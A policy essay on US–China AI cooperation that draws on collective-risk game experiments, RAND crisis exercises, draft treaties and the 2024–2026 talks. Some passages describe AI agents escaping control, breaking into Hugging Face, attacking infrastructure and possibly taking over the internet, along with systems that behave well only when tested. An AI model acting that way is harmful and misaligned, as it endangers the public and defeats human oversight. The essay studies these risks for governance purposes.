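Experiments can show how people behave when they all believe they face the same danger. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published a game that many others have since adapted. They gave each of 180 students €40 and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student could put up to €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If the fund fell short, they might lose everything they had left.

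Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent. Greater danger therefore produced more cooperation, but half the groups failed even at 90 percent, although everyone in them knew the odds and would have done better by succeeding. A student who gave a fair share kept €20 if the group succeeded, while a student in a group that gave nothing would keep €4 on average.

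*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) reports on a similar game, played online for 30 days by 286 people who changed groups each day. The risk of loss was 90 percent for half the game and 60 percent for the other half. Groups met the target 75 percent of the time at the higher risk and 48 percent at the lower.

The researchers also asked participants how much they would give depending on what the rest of the group did and believed. Participants offered about 34 of their 100 points if most of the others gave little and thought that little was enough. They offered 44 if the others gave a lot but did not think anyone had to, and 49 if the others gave little but thought everyone should give more. The others' views about what people should give had more influence than what the others gave. Szekely and colleagues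 conclude that high risk produces stronger norms, which erode less when the risk changes. If governments came to regard caution as normal while they were frightened, some of that caution might outlast the fear. However, the lower risk in this experiment was still 60 percent, and a government that had stopped worrying about AI would estimate a far lower risk.

### Accidents and quiet years

The effect of accidents on governments may be more complicated than accidents making them careful and quiet years making them complacent. *Is Adversity a School of Wisdom?* (Köke, Lange and Nicklisch, 2017) reports a more complicated pattern among players of a game. In one version, four players each received 25 tokens per round and faced a 50 percent chance that everyone would lose 20 of them. A player could pay 5 tokens to reduce that chance by 10 percentage points. The reduction was worth 2 tokens to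 the player who paid and 8 to the whole group, so each player was tempted to let the others pay.

Players were more likely to change their choice after a loss than when nothing went wrong, whether that meant starting to pay or stopping. They learned nothing new about the odds from a loss, so they seem to have judged their choices by the outcome.

If governments react in the same way, an accident would help most before there was an agreement. Afterwards, an accident could weaken the agreement, because a government would have accepted limits for the sake of safety and been harmed anyway. Years without an accident would tend to leave each government doing what it was already doing, which would help an existing agreement survive but make a new one less likely. No one could be sure why there had been no accidents. Supporters of the agreement would credit it, while opponents would say there had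 never been any danger.

Cooperation was also more stable when payments made a loss less likely than when they made it smaller. A pause in AI development is meant to make a disaster less likely, while stronger defenses mostly limit the damage. The finding is therefore a modest reason to think governments would find it easier to keep cooperating on prevention than on limiting damage.

After an accident, the company responsible would usually be the first to know, followed by its own government and then the rival government. The rival would learn of a public disaster almost at once but might never hear of an accident that stayed inside a laboratory. In that case, the company's own government could become much more frightened while the rival saw no reason to. In quiet years, concern would probably fade first in whichever country had more to gain from racing, and no event would alert the other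 country to the change.

Small accidents could also become too common to frighten anyone. RAND (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as AI agents spread through the economy. A government that had handled dozens of them might conclude that it could handle any AI incident.

### A crisis with no known culprit

An accident can bring rivals together only if they recognize it as an accident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND began running in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. They played the president's senior national security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

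The crisis began when a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and no one knew who was responsible. In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the organizers told participants that AI agents under no one's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had started taking over factories.

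Before the participants knew what had caused the attack, they could not settle on a response. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Once they learned that the cause was an escaped AI, all four groups said cooperation with China was vital, and they wished the two governments had set up a private channel beforehand.

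The participants turned to the rival government only after the organizers told them what had happened. In a real crisis, the president's advisers would have partial evidence from companies and intelligence agencies, and Beijing would have to reach the same conclusion separately. Even without the threat of war, OpenAI took four days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

The participants feared China as well as the AI, and they asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. In every exercise, at least some of them wanted plans to continue AI development because they expected to need AI for defense. None of the measures that Smith and colleagues list is a joint limit on AI. Even a severe accident might therefore lead to emergency cooperation and a faster race at the same time.

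### Unequal exposure and blame

The United States and China would probably suffer unequally from any AI disaster short of a permanent loss of control. *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 510 German students played a version of Milinski's game. A group that missed its target had a two-thirds chance of disaster. In some groups, a disaster took 75 percent of every player's remaining money. In others, it took 90 percent from three players and 60 percent from the other three.

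The researchers expected unequal exposure to make cooperation harder. Instead, 14 of the 21 unequal groups succeeded, compared with 8 of the 21 equal ones. A difference that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, which is too often to conclude that inequality helps, but there was no sign that it hurt. In successful groups, the less exposed players contributed 48 percent of the money, almost an equal share.

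However, in an earlier experiment that Waichman and colleagues discuss, groups did much worse when the richer players also faced the lower risk. This is the more worrying case for AI, because the leading country might also have the better defenses. But when Waichman and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which the richer players would lose a smaller share of their money, 59 percent of groups succeeded.

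The reasons for unequal exposure may matter as much as the inequality. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster* (2025), Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues put 164 people into groups of four and gave each person £10. If a group failed to collect £24, two of its members had a 50 percent chance of losing their remaining money and the other two had a 90 percent chance. When a lottery decided who got the safer positions, 76 percent of groups reached the target, compared with 40 percent when those positions went to the people who had done best at mental arithmetic.

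People in both safe and vulnerable positions gave less when the positions depended on merit, especially in the early rounds. It is not clear why. When Malthouse and colleagues asked what would be fair, the answers hardly differed between the two kinds of group. Perhaps people feel less responsible for a common problem when they think everyone has the position they deserve.

Governments rarely attribute their own safety to luck. Officials in Washington and Beijing mostly blame each other's models, so they can accept that the danger is shared and still expect the other side to bear the burden of reducing it. This shift toward blame begins in the country that feels threatened. Officials tend to make such accusations in public, so the other country usually learns of the shift at once. The rival may then respond to the accusation and give the danger less attention.

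### Confidence that control is solved

The leader would probably be the first to believe it had solved the control problem, because its companies have the most advanced systems to test. It might keep this secret to avoid alarming or helping the laggard.

Such confidence would remove much of the leader's reason to hold back, and the laggard would have trouble detecting the change. The laggard might notice that American officials had lost interest in talks, but an election or pressure from companies could also explain that. It might still consider racing very dangerous, assume that its rival did too, and so keep preparing for a mutual pause after the leader had privately decided to race.

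A government confident that it can control its AI could also be mistaken. A long period without accidents might come from good control, good luck, or systems that behave well only when they are being tested. Anthropic first judged that the 2026 break-ins were mainly operational failures, but withdrew that judgment in less than two months. A government that kept its supposed solution secret would miss outside criticism that might reveal such a mistake.

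### A change of government

When the American government changes its mind, the change is usually easy to see, because a new president makes speeches, signs orders and replaces officials, sometimes within hours of taking office. But Beijing also has to anticipate the next change. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could consider AI much more or much less dangerous than he does.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor. They note that an American party trying to stay in power through a four-year election cycle may choose policies against the country's long-term interests. A president who took the danger seriously might also hesitate to give up part of the American lead if a successor could abandon the agreement and blame the president for the loss.

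In China, changes at the top are rarer and harder to see. Ministries repeat Xi's phrases about human control and would probably keep doing so for a while even if he privately changed his mind. A new leader could keep the phrases but change what officials do about them, and Washington might be slow to notice.

An agreement could make both governments' policies less dependent on individual leaders by creating staff, routines and expectations. The experiment by Szekely and colleagues gives this idea some support, because norms formed even though participants had different partners every day. But those participants did not replace one another as governments do, and a newly elected government may have campaigned against the norm it inherits.

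### Not knowing where the danger begins

Two governments could agree that losing control would be terrible and still disagree about how close they were to it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each group member 5 cents. In the basic version, each member lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips.

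Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but they did not have to keep their pledges. In some groups, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. In others, the number of chips needed was uncertain, between 100 and 200.

| | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
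| Nothing uncertain | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Danger point uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about where the danger began destroyed it. When the students knew they needed 150 chips, a student who held back could cost themselves and every other student €15. When the danger point was somewhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Including the 5 cents it earned, such a chip was worth about 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the group, but most of these chips cost €1. Each student therefore had a reason to leave the buying to others.

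AI looks more like the uncertain case, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people can no longer control it. Each time a new model causes no disaster, officials may also come to think the danger point is further away than they had feared.

Governments could try to set a threshold themselves, such as a ban on training any model that has copied itself without permission. Waichman and colleagues think a threshold can be set politically, citing the 2°C limit on global warming as an example. Barrett and Dannenberg think only a threshold based on science would be credible. For AI, a political threshold might help governments coordinate, but each would know that going slightly over it might do no harm.

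### Suspicion of exaggeration

The students who did not know the danger point proposed higher targets than those who did, but then bought about half as many chips. They said in questionnaires that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Most of them also broke their pledges, whereas 98 percent of the other students kept or exceeded theirs. People who do not know the danger point may therefore overstate what is needed from everyone while planning to do less themselves.

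Some Chinese commentators think Americans exaggerate the danger of AI to keep China behind, and some American hawks think China talks about safety to gain time. Either group could be right about some people on the other side. The suspicion probably starts in the country that would have to give up more, and it soon becomes known in the other through official statements and the press.

The accused government can do little about this with words. It would be more convincing if it delayed one of its own models after a bad test result and showed the result to its rival. But a rival that suspects a trick may see even this as an attempt to win bigger concessions.

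### The approach of a decisive lead

The danger may grow as AI becomes more capable, but the reward for winning may grow too, so C can fall even when officials are as frightened as before.

Suppose two equally capable states each value defeat at 0, a safe victory at 1, and loss of control at −3. C is then 3, and a mutual pause is possible if they trust each other. Now suppose superintelligence seems close and would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so victory is worth 2. Loss of control is still worth −3, but C has fallen to 1.5, just below the threshold of 1.59 for equal states in the model by Roussel and colleagues, so both states would race. Their fear of losing control would have to double for C to return to 3.

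Roussel and colleagues expect something similar if states can change their policies over time. A state would pause until it had less to gain from further work on safety than from getting ahead of its rival. The fear might grow faster than the gain from getting ahead, particularly if the most advanced systems began to behave alarmingly in tests. But a company would see those results before its government did, and the rival government might never see them.

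The leader would be the first to know that a decisive lead was close. The laggard would have to guess from released products, chip purchases and perhaps espionage. If it underestimated the leader, it might keep to a pause that the leader was about to abandon. If it overestimated the leader, it might start racing, or even consider an attack, because of a breakthrough that had not happened. The leader could try to reassure the laggard by revealing what its systems could do, but if the lead was real, this would confirm that the laggard was as far behind as it feared.

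### From students to states

A student who can lose €20 in an economic game faces much lower stakes than a president who risks losing a war. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, identifies seven ways in which such games differ from climate policy, several of which also apply to AI. The players usually start with no history of cooperation or conflict, whereas the United States and China have plenty of both. Almost all the games represent cooperation as putting money into a common fund or taking less from it, whereas an AI agreement would require states to refrain from something potentially harmful. Many games also have a single threshold between safety and disaster.

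A difference more specific to AI is that no player in these games gains power over the others by refusing to cooperate, whereas the main reason governments give for racing is the advantage the winner would have. The games can therefore show how people respond to a common danger, but not whether that danger would outweigh the wish to win. Since many groups failed even without a prize for winning, it would be optimistic to expect fear alone to restrain two rival states.

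Governments can negotiate for years, consult experts, sign treaties and check on each other, while the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could only exchange proposals and pledges once before deciding. The students' failure suggests that promises are not enough when the danger point is unknown, but we can infer little from it about promises that the other side can verify.

RAND's exercises used people with more relevant experience, but all of them played Americans, so the organizers could not observe whether Beijing would have believed the American explanation or answered the call. The four exercises were part of a series of 52 covering nine scenarios. Girven describes the series as a way to help people prepare for crises, not to predict them. A version with Chinese and American teams in separate rooms, each with its own incomplete evidence, would better test whether an accident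 would bring the two governments together.

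## How unequal capabilities return in the terms of an agreement

Even if Washington and Beijing were equally afraid of losing control of AI, and each knew that the other was, they would still have to decide who stops what, who inspects whom and what each gets in return. These decisions involve relative gains, meaning what a state gains or loses compared with its rival. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think the two countries obviously share an interest in human survival. But their interests conflict over who ends up with more power in the outcomes between the best and the worst.

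### A freeze or a common ceiling

On a hypothetical scale of AI capability, the best American system scores 100, the best Chinese system scores 80, and each country gains 20 points a year. Both governments fear any system above 100. They could freeze each country at its current level, or set a common ceiling of 100 and let China reach it.

| | Freeze at current levels | Common ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
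| American level after a year | 100 | 100 |
| Chinese level after a year | 80 | 100 |
| Growth the United States gives up that year | 20 | 20 |
| Growth China gives up that year | 20 | 0 |
| American lead from then on | 20 | 0 |
| Who objects | China | United States |

Neither agreement allows a system above 100, so a government that cared only about loss of control would have little reason to prefer one to the other. The ceiling does let both countries run systems at 100, so an accident at that level could start in either. American negotiators could call the freeze fair because both countries give up the same growth, while Chinese negotiators could call the ceiling fair because both countries accept the same limit.

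Chinese commentators already expect the United States to use safety talks to make China's disadvantage permanent, and a freeze would do that. Trump and Bessent insist on keeping the American lead, and Chhabra (2025) urged the Senate to keep it as large as possible. Senator Jackson demanded equal ceilings in 1972 because the Soviet Union had more missiles, but a senator who wanted to protect an American lead in AI would have to argue against equal ceilings.

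Raising the ceiling only postpones the dispute. With a ceiling of 120, the United States would stop after one year and China after two. They would then have equal capabilities, but both would have passed the point they feared.

The model by Roussel and colleagues gives some idea of how uneven the terms might have to be. In the earlier case, the leader is ahead by 0.2. Under the same assumptions about luck and risk, if a permanent halt divides the value of a safe victory between the two states, each state keeps to the halt only if its share is worth more than racing alone.

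| Leader's share and laggard's share | Lowest C at which the leader keeps to it | Lowest C at which the laggard keeps to it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 2.23 | 0 |
| 72 and 28 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 88 and 12 | 0 | 3.56 |

The first row is the even split considered earlier, and the last gives each state a share equal to its chance of winning a careful contest. If both states are equally afraid, the halt that requires the least fear gives the leader a share of about 72 percent. The leader's share is larger because each state compares an agreement with what it could get by breaking it, and the leader could get more. This reasoning applies generally, but the exact figure depends on invented values.

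### Who has to open the door

Inspection is also unequal, because inspectors have to go where the chips are, and a country with most of the chips would receive most of the visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) studies how two governments could check where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a safety test used the real model.

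One of their imagined futures is close to the most extreme case of this. An American company working with its government builds an AI that can do nearly all the work people do remotely, and the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will rapidly improve itself and threatens war. The two governments then agree to inspections, mostly of the United States, so that China can see that American development is moving slowly. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

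Scher and Thiergart offer this as a plausible story, not a forecast. It shows that an agreement between very unequal powers could work with almost no inspection of the weaker one. But in the story, the United States opens its data centers because China has threatened a war that might turn nuclear, so the bargain depends more on that threat than on a shared fear of uncontrollable AI.

Washington would probably want some inspections in China too. Developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites, so 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each could do roughly the work of one with 100,000. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, as much as about 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could hide one. Chinese officials might be reluctant to let inspectors look for such sites for the same reason Khrushchev gave in the 1960s, when he said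 visitors would discover how weak the Soviet Union was.

The leader worries instead that inspectors will learn how to catch up. Some methods of checking would reveal a lot. For example, to rerun part of a company's training in a data center that both countries trust, inspectors would need the company's code. Other methods would reveal less. Engineers could limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would have to visit the site but would not need to see any code.

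Scher and Thiergart also like the idea of a tamper-resistant device, attached to each chip, that could confirm what the chip was doing without revealing the details. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. But most of the methods they describe need years of development, and until they are ready, governments would have to rely on more intrusive access. An early agreement would therefore expose more of the leader's secrets than a later one.

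Shared safety methods raise a similar problem. The leader's companies encounter new kinds of failure first, so they usually have more to teach. A company that learns from them how to make its models follow instructions gets a safer and better product, and can release it sooner. The laggard therefore gains more from sharing, although both countries benefit from fewer accidents. Negotiators could reduce this difference by starting with methods for detecting dangerous behavior, which improve products less than training methods do.

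### The case for keeping a lead

Some people, including Aschenbrenner (2024), conclude that a large American lead would do more for safety than an agreement between equals. In passages quoted in Brakel's *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), Aschenbrenner admits that controlling AI much smarter than people is "an unsolved technical problem" but warns that "the torch of liberty" would not survive if Xi got there first. A country far ahead can stop to work on safety without being overtaken. The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this point, since the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows.

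*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a more cautious version of the argument. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

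His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise hinder them. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

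*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also called for a ban on selling China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, and for action against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centers. In November, Amodei restated the third step of his plan as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

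The chip controls are there partly because the United States' lead may be too short to allow a year's slowdown. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, the United States could slow down for a year and stay ahead only if China also slowed down or the American lead grew, and Amodei asks for both. Anthropic has separately called for tighter controls on computing power as a way to lock in a democratic lead by 2028.

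This approach has an advantage over a treaty because most of it does not need China's consent. Scher and Thiergart accept that if export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, the US government could manage the danger through domestic regulation, at least for a while.

Its weakness is that a lead makes AI safer only if whoever holds it uses it to slow down. If the American government slowed down until China caught up, it would have no lead left and would have to race or negotiate as an equal. The people who value the lead most are often the least willing to use it this way. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected even to Amodei's version and sided with Trump, who had been posting about the need to win.

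### Why a laggard might refuse

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected more specifically that Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, but also wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models so that the American lead grows. Under these terms, China would get a lower risk of catastrophe but a worse position in everything else. This resembles the row in the model where the laggard gets 12 percent.

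Chinese leaders might still prefer those terms to a reckless race, but they would be less likely to if they expected the American lead to become decisive. Brakel argues that a great power facing permanent domination would probably attack first. Bauschard says that a lead which looks like a safety margin in Washington "could look like a closing window" in Beijing, and cites a 2025 warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became durable. The more slowly the United States used its lead, the longer China would have to act. China need not attack, and the threat of American retaliation would strongly discourage it, but it could instead respond by spending more and testing less.

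Brundage and Werner doubt that the American lead could last. They think chip controls have slowed China but have also taught its researchers to do more with fewer chips, and that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it could build a data center of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could. They therefore recommend reassuring Beijing. Washington could make clear that it did not intend to use AI to undermine the Chinese government, and could fund work that protects everyone, such as fixing weaknesses in widely used open-source software.

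These arguments count most against Amodei's third step. If China refused to coordinate, American companies could still admit evaluators, but they could slow down by only a few months before being overtaken. Their caution also would not protect against a Chinese system that escaped.

### A treaty and a threat

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 deals with unequal capabilities by relying on the common danger, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal from the same year relies on each side's ability to sabotage the other.

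Scher and colleagues assume that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They would ban any new training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of the computation involved. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Each country would have to place under monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. The draft agreement also prohibits research into more efficient training, because the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year.

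The draft agreement sets the same limits for the United States and China. They would at first be the only members of its governing council, which acts by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. But the agreement may preserve more of the American lead than Scher and colleagues suggest when they admit that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead". By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the ban allows, and they could go on running them. A Chinese company that was behind when the treaty took effect could not legally train a model to match the best American one, or look for a more efficient way to do it. The draft is therefore closer to the freeze in the earlier example than its equal limits suggest.

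The United States would lose some of its advantage in chips and the chance to extend its lead. Under the draft, sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, which would undo much of current American policy. Sales of the machines that make chips would need the council's consensus, so Washington could keep blocking them. China could therefore buy AI chips but not necessarily the machines to make its own. That is a plausible compromise between unequal powers, though Scher and colleagues instead justify it on the grounds that chips wear out in a few years, while a factory would keep supplying a country that had left the treaty.

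Verification is a weak point because a surprise inspection also needs the council's consensus, which means either superpower could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect each country's intelligence services to fill the gap, which favors the country with better spies. Inspectors would see the code and data for every approved training run, and the technical staff could not withhold any of their information from either government. American companies would have more to lose from this than Chinese ones.

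In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that they believe already exists. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state tries to dominate through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by secretly corrupting a training run or physically attacking a data center.

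A state might intervene in a rival's AI project because the rival could lose control of the AI or, if the project succeeds, use it to dominate other states. The threat of intervention therefore deters even a government that dismisses the risk of losing control, because its rivals can still stop its project out of fear of domination. A treaty based on shared exposure to that risk, however, gives such a government no reason to join.

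Hendrycks and colleagues allow a great deal of inequality in capability between states. They want states to keep competing and recommend that the United States make more of its own chips and adopt AI weapons. A state that is behind in AI can still damage a leader's data centers, and the leader may have more of them to target.

But this deterrent requires a minimum of strength, as nuclear deterrence did. Each side must be able to find and disrupt the other's most dangerous projects. If the leader's AI made its networks very hard to enter, the laggard could lose the option of covert sabotage just as the lead was becoming decisive. It could still bomb data centers, but that would mean war with a nuclear power. The laggard would also have to judge when ordinary progress had turned into a bid for dominance, and a mistake could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent. Hendrycks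 and colleagues list the choice of such thresholds among the problems that have no clean technical solution.

The two proposals differ less in practice than in principle, because under either one the weaker state needs to know what is happening inside the stronger state's data centers. Scher and colleagues would let members use cyberattacks or military force as a last resort against anyone building superintelligence, and would ask other members not to treat this as aggression. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to have some view into each other's data centers, so that nobody attacks by mistake.

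### Which measures need parity

A government can have selfish reasons to show a rival some of its safety precautions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects "self-interest" to drive each side's decisions about safety. Without information, he writes, leaders "will understandably assume the worst", which is that the other side has given up on safety to win. A country that shares some of its precautions gives its rival less reason to hurry and so makes itself safer, even if the two don't trust each other and aren't equally strong.

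However, openness about safety is hard to separate from openness about capability. A report that a new model failed a test for dangerous hacking also reveals how well it can hack. The leader may not want to publish such a report, and the laggard may be more alarmed after reading it.

The table ranks possible measures by how much parity they require, from least to most. The ranking is a judgment, and the details of a measure could move it up or down.

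| | What the leader gives up | What the laggard gives up | Parity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of serious incidents | Some embarrassment | Some embarrassment | None |
| Common rules for safe testing | A little time | A little time | None |
| Shared safety methods | Some know-how | Very little | Very little |
| Notice of large training runs | Secrecy about its plans | Secrecy about its weakness | A little |
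| Inspection of chips and data centers | Many secrets | Fewer secrets | Some, or payment to the leader |
| A slower pace for both | Part of its lead, if the laggard cheats | Its chance to catch up soon | A fair amount |
| A common ceiling | Its lead, once the laggard reaches the ceiling | Little at first | A great deal, or payment to the leader |
| An immediate halt | Its chance to win | Its chance to catch up | The most, or payment to the laggard |

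The incident channel of September 2026 belongs in the first row. A halt comes last because it holds each country at whatever capability level it has reached. If the two countries had equal capabilities, a halt and a common ceiling would be the same agreement, and most of the dispute would disappear.

Scher and colleagues outline similar steps toward their treaty. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and research on verification. They would then set up secure channels, give notice of large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. They would negotiate limits only after that. Scher and colleagues choose this order because arms control has usually developed in stages and because governments do not yet have the political will for more. This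 order also postpones the measures on which unequal powers disagree most.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues, however, that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. While the outcome of the race is uncertain, each government has some reason to want a guaranteed share. A government that had almost won would have much less reason to offer one.

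Thorbecke wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, with no trading of chips or tariffs for promises about AI. That should work for the first few measures in the table, which involve little sacrifice and need no concessions in return. Keeping the two separate would be much harder for a halt, because China most wants relief from chip controls and the United States can offer little else of equal value.

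## What the US–China talks of 2024 to 2026 produced

If a shared fear of uncontrollable AI can substitute for parity in capability, the talks between Washington and Beijing should show some sign of it. The best evidence would be an agreement aimed at loss of control in which the country ahead in AI gave up some capability. An agreement that required no sacrifice would be much weaker evidence, because two governments without that fear might also accept it. AI came up at seven meetings between May 2024 and November 2026, and almost everything the two governments agreed to required little sacrifice from either.

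### Geneva, Lima and Busan

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The meeting was about military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade. The governments issued separate accounts and no joint text. Washington complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Beijing about American restrictions on its technology. They did not hold a second round under Biden.

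On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment. The United States had roughly six times as many warheads as China, so parity was not necessary for this kind of agreement. But the leaders did not explain how either side could check compliance. They also did not address AI that analyzes signs of an attack or advises a president on whether to fire. Such AI could lead a person to make a terrible decision while formally in control.

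The United States had already adopted the rule as its own policy in 2022. MacCarthy and Schonander think that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Both writers recommend this approach as a model for later understandings. The announcement is weak evidence for the argument from shared exposure, because each government promised something it apparently wanted to do anyway.

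Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and agreed on a one-year trade truce. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries had good prospects for cooperating on AI, as well as on combating telecom fraud and infectious diseases. The White House's list of results included nothing on AI safety.

### From Beijing to New York

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Both governments announced talks, but the aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state groups comes from Bessent.

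Cooperation was limited even against misuse. Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing to help organizations protect their software against attacks that Mythos made possible. MacCarthy and Schonander report that it grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, though it later lifted the restriction on Fable. There was good reason for caution, since a model that finds weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers, but the US side still chose to protect itself and its partners and leave China to manage alone.

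Reuters reported in July that the next round would be the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump, according to Asia Times (2026). Shortly before that round, a post from the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), said that the talks should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that American rules should apply to American companies first. Many observers read these two principles as Beijing's conditions. The Center for American Progress, which discusses the post, also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Americans had suggested a looser arrangement, in which AI companies in both countries would "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

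The talks took place in New York on September 20, as part of a meeting about trade. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, attended for the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which says only that the teams discussed it. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a formal means of communication, with an emergency line for AI incidents. On September 24, a New York Times reporter asked Guo whether China could confirm this, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Two days later, China's published summary of the summit confirmed a channel.

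### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Each government then published a list of results, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. The lists match closely in substance. They announce a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents.

| | White House | Chinese government |
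|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Asked about this on September 26, China's foreign ministry said that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to CCTV News. The ministry did not say that China had adopted the term, and the Chinese list did not use it. The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows that an American official can announce an agreement that Chinese officials would describe more cautiously, which matters for the later claims about military AI.

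Neither list defined the risks, mentioned loss of control, or set a limit on development. In his meeting with Trump on September 24, Xi spoke of human control and of guarding together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

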